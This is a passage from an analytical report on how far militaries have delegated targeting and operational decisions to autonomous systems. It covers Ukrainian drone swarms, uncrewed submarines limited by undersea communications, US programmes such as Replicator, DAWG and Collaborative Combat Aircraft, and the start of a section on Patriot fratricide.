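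The groups are still small. Ukrainian units began with three drones and reached roughly eight to ten in some missions, while Swarmer advertises control of hundreds by one operator. Fink told investors in May 2026 that nearly 50 units had used Swarmer's platform in more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, according to a transcript from MarketBeat (2026). A year earlier, the reported number of *swarm* missions was just over a hundred, so most of the 100,000 were probably flights in which the software did something simpler, perhaps with a single drone.

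Pavlenko told Rozouvan in July 2026 that swarming software "is not combat proven yet". Pavlenko counts only software that coordinates several drones in a strike with no operator involved, while Fink's groups have an operator who marks the targets, so both accounts can be right. On either account, nobody had shown that a large group could find its own targets and share them out in combat.

Failed equipment also delays the delegation of decisions to machines, even where no rule forbids it, because soldiers who have paid for one failed upgrade are slow to pay for another. Ukrainian units took up AI-guided drones in March 2024 but had largely lost interest by June, after a company sold cheap kits without training and crews set them up badly.

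### Is a national interceptor network still tactical?

Ten drones that divide ten target trucks among themselves are fighting a single engagement. A national air-defence network is harder to classify as tactical, operational or strategic. Ukraine already has many of the parts, including radars, a shared picture of the sky on its crews' tablets, and interceptors that people can fly from other regions. People still decide which weapon meets which target. Suppose that software made this decision for the whole country and launched interceptors without human approval.

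The calculation would resemble Swarmer's, except that the value of stopping each drone now matters as much as the chance of stopping it. Ukraine's interceptors succeed in more than 60 percent of missions, according to Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council. If each attempt has an independent 60 percent chance of success, the first interceptor sent at a Shahed adds 60 percentage points to the chance of stopping it. A second adds only 24, because it matters in just the 40 percent of cases in which the first misses. If one interceptor is left, the network can send it as a second shot at a drone heading for a power station or as a first shot at a drone heading for a village. The second shot is better only if stopping the drone aimed at the power station is worth more than 2.5 times as much as stopping the other (0.60 ÷ 0.24).

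Somebody has to set that ratio, a choice Goldfarb and Lindsay would call judgment. A program that makes thousands of these decisions will apply the ratio far more consistently than tired officers would. A minister or general can make the hard decision in advance by setting it, but if engineers leave a default value in the code, nobody with authority may ever have decided how to value the village.

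There is a good case for calling such a network a step upward. Ukraine destroyed more than 8,000 drones and missiles in October 2026, about 260 a day, so one rule for allocating weapons would shape the whole country's defence and determine which regions run short. It could also save weapons one night for use the next. Suppose a city has 300 interceptors, 200 drones are approaching, and intelligence analysts expect 300 more tomorrow. If the program holds back 100 interceptors, the city will suffer more damage tonight but have some defence tomorrow. Sequencing engagements over several days like this is rung 4.

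The case against calling the network's role operational starts with the defender's limited freedom. Russia chooses the time, the route and the number of drones, and the network can only respond to what is already in the air. Its aim never changes, and its work ends when the raid does. It cannot open an offensive, and when it works properly the enemy loses only uncrewed drones. The automatic air-defence modes on warships also assign weapons to incoming missiles, and few people would say that a ship in that mode is running a campaign.

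A network can cover a whole country and still be tactical if people set the priorities, decide how many interceptors to hold in reserve and choose where the launch crews go, while the software only matches interceptors to drones for one night. It would become operational if the software set the reserve or moved crews between regions for the coming week. The change could be hard to notice, because a program set to minimise damage over the next seven days instead of tonight would start to ration interceptors without anyone intending it to plan a campaign.

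## Do undersea communication limits force submarines to act alone?

The operators who launch interceptors over Ukraine usually have a working radio link but little time to decide. A submarine following a ship may have hours to decide, but ordinary radio cannot reach it deep under water, and replying may reveal its position. Several navies are building uncrewed submarines for voyages of weeks, so if lost contact ever forces a military to let machines run small campaigns, it will probably happen first with these submarines.

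### Why radio fades in seawater

Salt makes seawater conduct electricity. A radio wave drives electric currents in the water, and these turn the wave's energy into heat. The skin depth, δ, is the distance over which the wave's strength falls to about 37 percent of what it was:

δ = √(2 / (ωμσ))

Here ω is 2π times the frequency, μ is the magnetic permeability of water (about 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre) and σ is its conductivity. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical conductivity of 4 siemens per metre. The skin depth is then about 1.8 metres at 20 kilohertz and 29 metres at 76 hertz. Twenty metres of water cut the 20-kilohertz signal to less than a fifty-thousandth of its strength but only halve the 76-hertz signal.

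| Method | How far it gets through water | Data rate | Can a submerged vessel reply the same way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite radio, 300 megahertz | Skin depth about 1.5 centimetres | High | Only with an antenna above the surface |
| Very low frequency radio, 20 kilohertz | Skin depth 1.8 metres | About 300 bits a second | No |
| Extremely low frequency radio, 76 hertz | Skin depth 29 metres | A few characters a minute | No |
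| Sound | Many kilometres | A few kilobits a second at long range | Yes, but others may hear it |
| Light | Typically 10–20 metres | Very high in clear water | Yes, to a vessel close by |

The low frequencies carry messages only from shore to submarine because the transmitters are too large for a submarine to carry. Until 2004, the US Navy sent its 76-hertz signals from two sites in Wisconsin and Michigan, and the antenna at one of them was about 52 kilometres long. A submarine can receive such signals by trailing a wire. At three characters a minute, a 200-character order would take over an hour to send, so the navy used the system mainly to tell submarines to come up and listen on a faster channel.

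Submarines can hold a two-way conversation using sound. *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026) gives the speed of sound in seawater as about 1,500 metres a second, so a message takes about 67 seconds to travel 100 kilometres, and a question and its answer take a little over two minutes. The data rate is a bigger problem. At one kilobit a second, a 100-kilobyte sonar image takes more than 13 minutes to send, and an enemy with underwater microphones can listen the whole time.

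A submarine can also come up and raise a mast, or float an antenna buoy. Either restores an ordinary radio link, at the risk of detection by radar, camera or radio direction finder. Suppose it takes ten minutes to rise, send a report and get an answer. A target ship moving at 10 knots covers about 3 kilometres in that time, which may spoil an attack but often won't.

Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy officers writing about drones launched from submarines, make the same distinction. They accept that long-range communication is possible if the navy disregards the risk of an enemy detecting or intercepting it, though they expect it to be infrequent and limited to status updates. Physics makes contact slow and sparse, but it is rare mostly because navies want their vessels to stay hidden.

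### The vessels in late 2026

Boeing's Orca, built for the US Navy, has to come near the surface regularly because its batteries rely on a diesel generator that needs air, and it can use radio while it is there. The navy wanted Orca mainly to lay mines in secret. The vehicle is about 26 metres long with its payload section, which can hold about 8 tons. Boeing claimed a range of 6,500 nautical miles for the prototype that preceded it. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for the US Congress, found Orca at least three years late and at least $242 million, or 64 percent, over its original cost estimate. Boeing delivered the first test vehicle in December 2023.

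Anduril's Ghost Shark has less need to come up. It is based on the company's Dive-XL, which runs entirely on batteries and can travel more than 2,000 nautical miles, according to Fletcher (2026) in *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel*. Travelling 2,000 nautical miles would take about 28 days at an assumed speed of 3 knots. The US Navy chose Dive-XL for its own programme in March 2026.

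Australia has moved faster with Ghost Shark than the United States did with Orca. Warsight's *New payloads take Australian navy to next milestone in uncrewed system development* (2026) dates the first prototype to April 2024, an A$1.7 billion fleet contract to August 2025 and the first production vehicle to January 2026. By October 2026, the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, was saying that deliveries to the navy were accelerating.

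For a long time Australia did not disclose what its Ghost Shark vehicles would carry. On 19 October 2026 it showed three payloads in Sydney, which were sea mines, a swarm of Altius-600 loitering munitions and a supply cache, as Arthur (2026) reported in *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads*. *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes a video that shows a 12-tube launcher and two masts that the vehicle can raise. The minister's release, which Luck (2026) reprints in *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities*, refers to the "development and integration" of payloads, so Ghost Shark can carry weapons, but there is no public evidence yet that it patrols with them.

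Manta Ray is an unarmed demonstrator vehicle that Northrop Grumman built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It went through sea trials off southern California in early 2024. It saves energy by gliding, and it can anchor itself to the seabed and wait there with most of its systems off. Such a vehicle could stay at sea far longer than its battery would last if it kept moving.

China is testing two competing types of submarine drone off Hainan, according to *China's New Giant Submarine Drone Mothership* (Sutton, 2026). They are 35 and 45 metres long and around six to eight times the overall size of Orca. A ship under construction in Shanghai could probably carry four of them in its hangar, and *Second Chinese Submarine Drone Mothership Emerges* (Rogoway, 2026) reports a smaller mothership. Sutton expects the drones to have a long-range combat role, possibly off the west coast of the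 United States, but China has not declared the programme, and analysts cannot determine a vessel's orders from satellite pictures of its hull.

Another Chinese vessel appears to carry missiles. Fox and Lion's *China Tests Unique Trimaran Submersible With 16 Missile Tubes* (2026) summarises Sutton's finding that an uncrewed craft at Huludao has at least 8 tubes and probably 16 to 18. It runs on diesel engines with a snorkel and has to surface to launch. Human operators could authorise a launch once it surfaces, so the limits of underwater communication cannot be the reason to leave that decision to software.

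### Finding the way and choosing the target

A vehicle does need a great deal of autonomy to spend four weeks under water. Satellite navigation doesn't work there, so it has to keep track of its own position, as a jammed drone does, and can check that position against the shape of the seabed. It also has to avoid fishing nets and other vessels, ration its battery, and decide whether a leak is serious enough to turn back. Nobody ashore can do these things for it. But it could do all of them for a month without permission to attack anything, in which case it would not be on the ladder of delegated decisions.

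The simplest way for a navy to keep the attack decision with people is a standing order such as "record every submarine, attack nothing". A standing order can also delegate that decision to the vehicle. "Attack any warship of this class once the war has begun" puts the vehicle on rung 2, though someone must still tell it when the war begins and ends. The one-way radio links can carry that message, provided the vehicle comes shallow enough on schedule to receive it.

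Geographic limits confine attacks to a stretch of sea where people expect only enemy ships. They depend on the vehicle estimating its position accurately. If its position error grows by 0.2 percent of the distance travelled, the vehicle could be off by 4 nautical miles after travelling 2,000, enough to put it on the wrong side of a boundary. Planners can shrink the permitted area by a margin for error, or require the vehicle to get a position fix before it arms any weapon.

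A stricter rule would let the vehicle find and follow a target but require it to report and receive approval before it fires. Such a rule could draw on an article about crewed submarines in the archive of the Naval Submarine League, an American association. The article proposes that a submarine's orders define four conditions of connectivity and state which times, places or tactical events bring each into force. For an uncrewed vehicle, finding a target worth attacking could be one of those events.

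The rule keeps authority with people only if the vehicle holds fire when nobody answers. An enemy who knows this can stop the vehicle from firing by jamming the reply, so a navy at war would be under pressure to change the default to "proceed" after, say, an hour's silence. That would be a one-line change in the orders, and it would put the vehicle on rung 2 in exactly the circumstances the rule was meant to cover.

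The choice of payload can more firmly limit what a submarine does alone. A submarine with only sensors cannot attack. One that lays mines at coordinates an officer chose doesn't select targets either, but the mines may, as the Cold War CAPTOR mine did. In that case, the navy has delegated the choice of target to the mines for as long as they stay active, even though the submarine has no authority to make it.

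A loitering munition such as the Altius-600 can use an ordinary radio once it leaves the water, so a distant operator could look through its camera and approve the target. The submarine would decide at most when to launch. This is a good argument against the claim that weapons launched underwater must be autonomous, but it fails if the enemy jams radio signals as thoroughly as both armies do in Ukraine.

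### What submarine captains may decide alone

Navies have long sent out submarines that can't ask for instructions. Paulo Frade, who commanded the Portuguese submarine *Arpão* from 2016 to 2018, describes the arrangement in *Leading in the Dark* (Frade, 2026). Headquarters ashore transmits while the submarine listens, and a reply may take hours, if one comes at all. Captains therefore sail with orders they have to interpret, and base serious decisions on their understanding of what their superiors want.

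Frade recounts following a contact for almost nine hours. The crew classified and reclassified it three times before Frade ordered "weapons free". Portugal was not at war in those years, so this was presumably an exercise. Frade describes another contact that behaved like a merchant ship for long stretches, until small changes in its movements suggested it was something else. On one occasion, switching on a sensor might have removed the doubt within minutes but would have risked exposing the submarine. Frade argues that no current system can judge which information to trust or when the picture is good enough to act on.

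The claim about timing is weaker than the claim about trust, since target-recognition software already acts when a score passes a threshold. Frade's account supports the claim about trust quite well. Temperature layers bend sound, noise hides it, and enemy crews try to sound like something else. Recordings of such encounters are also much scarcer than drone video of trucks, and navies keep them secret. Frade now works for a company that makes submarine weapons, which if anything is a reason to speak well of automation.

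A captain's delegated authority comes with responsibility that software does not inherit. *The Commanding Officer*, a chapter of US Navy Regulations, makes a captain's responsibility for the command absolute and the authority equal to it. An admiral can dismiss a captain who sinks a ferry, and the captain knows this while deciding. No one aboard an uncrewed submarine is in that position. Frade's last rule also relies on captains to know when to wait, because they must delay if the consequences of a mistake could spin out of control. A programmer could easily write "wait if unsure", but not a rule for recognising which mistakes could escalate.

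Even crewed submarines do not always act alone. In 1982, during the Falklands War, the British submarine *Conqueror* shadowed the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* while ministers in London decided whether it could attack. It then sank the cruiser, killing 323 people. Another article in the Naval Submarine League's archive uses the case to show how difficult submarine warfare becomes in a limited war, when the highest levels of government take part in the decision to fire a torpedo and rarely decide quickly. The episode is also evidence against the idea that isolation forces governments to leave such decisions to the submarine. The British government kept the decision because it was concerned about escalation, and *Conqueror* could follow its target until the answer came.

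Staying hidden can reduce a submarine's need to act quickly. The Naval Submarine League also published a complaint that planners demand constant two-way contact with missile submarines because land-based missiles need it. Bombers and land-based missiles may have to launch before an attack destroys them, whereas a submarine that the enemy cannot find can wait for orders. An uncrewed submarine on the seabed can wait even longer, because it has no crew to feed and no sailors die if it is lost by waiting too long.

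Landreth and Pfau would nonetheless loosen control over submarine-launched drones, partly because keeping a person in the loop for every vehicle takes too many people. The same shortage is driving swarm software in Ukraine. It is a reason to let vehicles search and divide up areas by themselves, but a much weaker reason to let them fire, since a submarine may make hundreds of search decisions on a patrol and perhaps no attacks.

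### Is a long patrol an operational role?

Captains on crewed patrols do make decisions at the operational level. According to the US Navy's *Submarine Force adds Operational Level of War course to officer training pipeline*, future captains spend a week studying major operational plans and rules of engagement. Vice Admiral Daryl Caudle, then commander of the submarine force, said this level of command connects tactical objectives with strategic goals. A captain out of contact has to judge whether sinking a tanker is worth revealing the submarine before a larger operation the next day.

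A long mission does not by itself put a machine on rung 4. If a Ghost Shark spends 28 days at sea under orders to watch one strait for two weeks and another for the next two, it handles thousands of details, but an officer has set the order of the tasks, so the patrol is closer to a long errand than to a campaign. If it lays a minefield that closes a port, the effect on the campaign may be large, but the officer still made the decision to close the port.

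If the orders were to "disrupt shipping between these two islands for a month", a vehicle carrying mines and a dozen munitions would have to decide whether to mine the northern channel first, whether to save its munitions for a convoy, and when to lie still because patrols are looking for it. These are small-scale rung 4 decisions made with no human in the loop, and the equipment needed to attempt them is close to what Australia showed in October. No navy has publicly given an uncrewed submarine such an order, but that is weak reassurance because Australian officials have been very guarded about their plans and China has been silent about its own.

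A navy might delegate the decision to attack to an armed autonomous underwater vehicle without calling it delegation. The ethics paper *When robots rule the waves* discusses the legal question of whether such a vehicle is a vessel or a weapon. If it's a weapon, an admiral can say that a person made the decision at launch, as with a torpedo. That is reasonable for a torpedo that runs for a few minutes, but less reasonable for a vehicle that has been at sea for three weeks, because the ships in the area will have changed and there may be a ceasefire.

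### Guarding cables and trailing missile submarines

The Australian release lists protecting undersea infrastructure as one of the vehicles' uses. Omeke and colleagues say that submarine cables carry 99 percent of intercontinental data traffic. A vehicle on guard would typically face a merchant ship dragging its anchor towards a cable, either as sabotage or by mistake. A ship 5 kilometres away and moving at 10 knots would reach the cable in 16 minutes. That gives the vehicle time to surface and raise the alarm, so that a coastguard can radio the ship. Sinking the ship would kill civilians, whereas a repair ship can mend a damaged cable.

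Cables also stay in one place, so the vehicles guarding them need not lose contact. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) describes seabed docking stations, some wired to the shore, where a vehicle could recharge, upload its data and receive new instructions without surfacing. It found no such commercial product at the time. If navies build these stations, cable protection will be one of the undersea jobs with the least reason to let a vehicle decide on its own to attack.

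Following a ballistic-missile submarine is harder and far more dangerous, and battery-powered vehicles are poorly suited to it because their range falls sharply as they speed up. The power needed to move through water rises with roughly the cube of speed, so going four times as fast takes about 64 times the power and cuts the range to about a sixteenth. A vehicle that can travel 2,000 nautical miles at 3 knots can travel only about 125 at 12 knots, which drains its battery in about ten hours. A nuclear-powered submarine can outrun it. Larger Chinese vessels may do better, and a navy could post many small vehicles outside a base and have each follow the submarine for a short distance.

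Such a vehicle would matter strategically even if it were unarmed and made no decision beyond "keep following". Missile submarines are valuable because an enemy can't find them. A government that discovered drones behind several of its submarines at once could take this as preparation for a first strike, and its captains might sink the drones, which costs no lives and so may seem a cheap thing to do. (Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed uncrewed torpedo, belongs with the question of retaliation.)

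If the drone carried torpedoes and had a rule to return fire, the danger would be even greater. The rule would look like self-defence on rung 2, but by following it the drone could destroy part of another country's nuclear arsenal hours before anyone ashore on either side knew that the two vessels had met.

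## Has the United States fielded autonomy at scale?

So far, American programmes have increased the number of drones far more than the authority given to them, despite the government's ambition and spending plans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force, and in 2026 the Trump administration requested $54.6 billion for a single group that develops autonomous weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, treats whether the military can change that much in the near future as a separate question.

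### Thousands promised, hundreds delivered

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, wanted them to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. Most would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders can accept losing many. An enemy would face many small targets instead of a few large ones, and might have to fire missiles that cost far more than the drones they destroyed.

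The Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by the deadline, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The Pentagon has released too little information for outsiders to check that count. In June 2025 Hegseth told Congress of "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands, which could be true even if only hundreds were in service. Even the full target was modest compared with Ukraine's use of cheap drones, which some estimates put at up to 10,000 a month.

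Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation to explain the shortfall. Some systems were unfinished, or existed only as concepts, when the Pentagon selected them. Others were unreliable, slow to build or too expensive. The Switchblade 600, one of the attack drones chosen for Replicator, costs well over $100,000, while a Ukrainian drone for the same purpose can cost as little as $300. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programmes to Replicator and secured another $200 million for 2024. The combined $500 million would buy at most 5,000 Switchblades at $100,000 each, leaving nothing for boats, underwater vehicles or software.

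These problems fit the skeptics' argument that armies are slow to adopt new equipment, but they are weak evidence of how much authority the Pentagon would give its drones once it had them. The trouble with Replicator's software is better evidence of that.

### One program for many kinds of drone

The Pentagon struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them. Replicator's equipment included the Switchblade, the Altius-600, two other small aircraft and some uncrewed boats, and a single piece of software would have to direct them all together.

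The program must first be able to exchange messages with every drone, but drones from different makers often use different message formats and controls. To make eight kinds of drone work with five command systems, engineers need 40 separate connections (8 × 5). With a common standard they need 13, one for each kind of drone and one for each command system.

The drones must then act together. Suppose two kinds, one flying at 100 km/h and the other at 185 km/h, have to reach a target 100 kilometres away at the same moment. The faster ones must leave about 28 minutes later. If a headwind delays the slow group, the software has to hold the fast group back or attack with half the force. Jamming can also block messages between drones, so that two attack one truck and none attack the next.

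The Pentagon hired seven companies to work on Replicator's autonomy and command software. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still thought that swarming would probably require further advances in AI, communications or both. A contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, was paused after a software fault made autonomous boats collide in a test off California in summer 2025.

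Later in 2026, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who runs Replicator's successor, described a simpler obstacle. A special forces group he visited in Alabama was exercising with six to eight drone systems, each of which required different skills. Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* reports his proposal to pick one or two and standardise them across the whole formation. Standardising may do more for swarms in the short run than better AI would. Software cannot allocate targets among drones it cannot communicate with, so common standards are a precondition for rung 3 of the ladder, where machines allocate targets.

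### What Congress has paid for

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) took over Replicator in late 2025. It received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026. The request for fiscal 2027 was $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much.

The administration put only $1 billion of the request in the ordinary defence budget. It sought the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* notes that this route would give DAWG up to five years to commit the money, so it could wait for the technology to mature. But reconciliation also required Congress to pass a second, more contentious bill.

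| Money for DAWG | Amount | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | Provided |
| Fiscal 2027, ordinary budget request | $1 billion | Not enacted |
| Fiscal 2027, House committee's bill | $1 billion | Not enacted |
| Fiscal 2027, Senate committee's bill | $3 billion in additional funding | Not enacted |
| Fiscal 2027, reconciliation request | $53.6 billion | Not enacted |

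The two committee figures come from the House Appropriations Committee and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. On 23 November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026). Congress had not settled the ordinary budget either, so nearly eight weeks into the fiscal year it had approved none of the $54.6 billion.

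DAWG did have some other money. The reconciliation law of 2025 set aside $2.5 billion for small drones and, according to senators, also included significant funding for DAWG. But the Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that almost a year after the law passed, Pentagon officials had committed only half of the funds. It argues that steady annual budgets work better than one-time infusions, partly because the stopgap laws that Congress often passes when a budget is late do not extend reconciliation programmes.

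Even the full $54.6 billion would not have bought a complete autonomous force. The request was for research and development, and Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, a Pentagon budget official, said such money typically does not buy large lots of any one thing. But DAWG was at least working on the tools Replicator lacked. The acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* that its staff were testing "orchestration tools for autonomy" alongside the companies that make them.

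Marks says all of DAWG's systems are classified. The lack of public evidence that DAWG has reached rung 3 is therefore weaker evidence that it hasn't than it would be for a Ukrainian company that advertises every success.

### Can people supervise 30,000 drones?

Another programme, Drone Dominance, buys simpler drones and has moved faster. In early 2026 it invited 25 makers to Fort Benning in Georgia, where experienced military operators trained for two hours on each system and then flew it against targets up to 10 kilometres away. Travis Metz, the programme's manager, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March that the winners would receive orders for 30,000 small attack drones, at $5,000 each, for delivery within five months (*To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). He expected the military to use most of them in training. Metz also said that Ukraine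 built about 4.5 million drones in 2025, a rate at which it would build 30,000 in about two and a half days.

Some makers at Fort Benning dealt with poor radio conditions by using fibre-optic cable, and others used automatic target recognition for the last 100 metres. Senator Jack Reed asked how the Pentagon would prevent miscalculation with many autonomous systems in use. Metz replied, "The operators are on the loop on this 100 percent of the time."

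Metz also told the senators that in the next round, due in August, a task force would try to knock the drones down and would jam their communications and satellite navigation. Jamming makes it harder to keep an operator on the loop, because an order to stop must be able to reach the drone. A cable solves this over short distances, but a drone that loses its radio link 5 kilometres from the target must either abort or continue unsupervised. Metz's assurance can hold for such drones only if they abort, which would make them much less useful under heavy jamming.

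In the first days of the attack on Iran, American forces also launched LUCAS, a cheap drone reverse-engineered from the Iranian Shahed-136. Reed said they had deployed hundreds of one-way attack drones. The drones were used in quantity, but the original Shahed flies to coordinates that people load before launch. Such an attack gives the drone no more authority than an older cruise missile had.

LUCAS may gain more autonomy, because the Pentagon has chosen Shield AI, an American company, to install its Hivemind piloting software on the drone. Once Hivemind is installed, a group of LUCAS drones would be on rung 3 if the software let them divide targets among themselves and commanders allowed them to do it.

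People can approve strikes by thousands of systems at once if a headquarters adds officers and checks fixed targets the day before, so Defense One's warning that such approval becomes "a mathematical impossibility" is too strong. Individual approval breaks down when drones find hundreds of moving targets within a few minutes, and so far the United States has not publicly shown a swarm that can do this. In any case, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment, which need not mean approval of every shot.

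### A four-star command for drones

U.S. Southern Command, which directs American military operations in Central and South America and the Caribbean, set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in April 2026 (U.S. Southern Command, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). On 30 September Hegseth announced a much larger command for the whole military, also called Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom.

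An officer of four-star rank, the highest in normal use, would lead AutoWarCom. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". The armed services recruit and train people and buy equipment, while the existing combatant commands mostly direct forces that the services supply. AutoWarCom would do some of both. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command under Owen West, a former energy trader and marine, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL.

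On 30 November West and Strasiser sent senior Pentagon leaders a one-page memo, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, made public two days later. It set these deadlines:

- By 4 December 2026, send guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- By 31 December, confer with Congress about the command's powers, including powers to buy equipment.
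- By 7 January 2027, send President Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander.
- By 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin its work.

Only Congress can authorise a new combatant command of this kind. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved an annual defence policy bill that would create one for robotic and autonomous systems. A committee staff member told Breaking Defense that the command would later hand the job of preparing uncrewed forces to the services (*SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, 2026). Congress had not passed the bill by 3 September, according to the Congressional Research Service. As a fallback, West and Strasiser write that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". In October, Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder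 Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up money is also uncertain because it is supposed to come from the reconciliation bill.

The authorities in West and Strasiser's memo would pass from one official to another. AutoWarCom's approved mission is to bring the military and industry together to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. It assigns no decisions to machines. If the new commander sends 500 drones to the Pacific and keeps 300 in reserve, a person has made an operational decision, even if each drone can only steer to a chosen target. The command therefore raises the human organisation of uncrewed systems to the operational level, but leaves operational decisions with people.

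A single headquarters could still affect machine authority indirectly. It could force manufacturers to adopt the common standards that swarm software needs. It would also collect records from exercises across the military, which would help engineers train and test that software. Its commander would have a professional interest in showing what autonomous forces can do, and so might rate the benefits of delegation higher and the harm from accidents lower than would a regional commander who has other forces to use.

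There is also reason to expect more caution. Responsibility for drones is now scattered among the services and several offices. With a four-star commander in charge, Congress would have an obvious person to question after an accident, and the Senate committee's bill would require a central record of incidents.

### Uncrewed fighters

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A, and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A, which it calls Fury. The Y stands for prototype, F for fighter and Q for uncrewed.

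Flight-control software keeps such a jet stable and on course. A separate program, which the Air Force calls mission autonomy software, turns an instruction into actions. For example, a pilot in a crewed fighter might tell the drone to search the sky 40 kilometres ahead. The software would choose the route and height, keep clear of other aircraft and decide when to switch on the radar, none of which requires authority to attack.

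Evertiq's *US Air Force awards GA-ASI production contract for FQ-42A CCA* (2026) describes the General Atomics jet as part of a new generation of "semi-autonomous" combat aircraft. Under the Pentagon's directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected. But people also use the term for an aircraft that mostly flies itself, so the label alone does not show who authorises the use of its weapons.

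In the most important weapons test so far, a YFQ-42 launched an AIM-120 from its internal bay, Singsit (2026) reported on 2 December in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. The AIM-120 is an air-to-air missile that flies towards the target's expected position and then uses its own radar to steer over the last stretch. The test proved that the jet can carry the missile internally and release it in flight, which is difficult because the doors have to open and the missile has to drop clear of the aircraft. But the same launch would be possible if a person on the ground had picked the target and sent the command to fire, so the test is no evidence that the mission software can tell an enemy fighter from a friendly one.

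The Air Force ordered aircraft before that test. In June 2026 it awarded the first production contracts to both makers (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). It also selected six companies for mission autonomy software (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*). The competition for the autonomy system was continuing (Aviation Week, *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics*), so the Air Force had committed to the aircraft before it settled on the software that would direct them.

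Replicator also chose hardware before it had software that could command it, but the risk is smaller with the jets. There are two types of jet rather than a mix of aircraft and boats, and separate contracts for hardware and software should let the Air Force change the software without replacing the aircraft. Those contracts also mean that the jets could be given more authority after delivery.

By the end of July, the first Fury built in Ohio had left the production line and General Atomics had begun manufacturing its own jet, according to *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026). The Air Force now plans to have at least 500 collaborative combat aircraft by 2032, Trevithick (2026) reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*.

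A fleet of 500 drones would not by itself require the Air Force to let them choose targets. The Senate committee's bill would set a minimum of 1,800 fighters, so there would be fewer than one drone for every three fighters. The pressure to do so depends on how many drones one pilot has to direct at once. If the pilot must approve every shot while enemy aircraft close 50 kilometres at a combined speed of 2,000 km/h, the pilot has 90 seconds. If each check takes 15 seconds, approving one shot for each of four drones takes a minute. Eight drones would take two minutes, so the pilot would have to approve some shots as a group or let the drones decide.

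### How far up the ladder?

| Programme | Scale | What the machine does in known use or tests | Highest rung with public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Hundreds fielded by August 2025 | Steers to a target; software to command mixed swarms fell short | 1 |
| Drone Dominance | 30,000 drones on order in March 2026 | Helps some drones through the last 100 metres | 1 |
| LUCAS | First combat use in 2026, against Iran | Flies to a set location | 1 |
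| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | In early production | Flies and launches a missile, which steers itself at the end | 1 |

The United States has fielded cheap drones in quantity and is on its way to fielding uncrewed fighters. Despite three years of effort and a very large budget request, it has not yet publicly fielded autonomy above rung 1 at scale in these programmes. Older weapons had more authority, such as the CAPTOR mine, which chose its own target during the Cold War.

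This supports the skeptics on timing. It is weaker support for their belief that people will choose to keep the important decisions, because nobody had to refuse a working swarm permission to choose its targets. Replicator fell short because of unfinished designs, high prices and software that did not work well enough, and DAWG's plans stalled in Congress over how to pay for them.

Progress may also come less evenly than the record of deliveries suggests. DAWG wants software that engineers can load onto any cheap drone. If it succeeds and the drones share a common standard by then, the Pentagon could move thousands of them from rung 1 to rung 3 with a software update and a change of orders, without building new aircraft.

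## When have militaries taken authority back from machines?

A commander who can give a machine more authority by changing its orders can take it away in the same way. Skeptics of machine-speed war rely on this, and accidents are their best evidence, because a military that has just shot down its own aircraft has good reason to put people back in charge. The best-documented cases of fratricide, the military term for strikes on one's own side or allies, involve the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that killed three British and American airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

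### Patriot before 2003

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van with a small crew. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever its software classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode is rung 2 of the ladder of delegated decisions, with a human on the loop.

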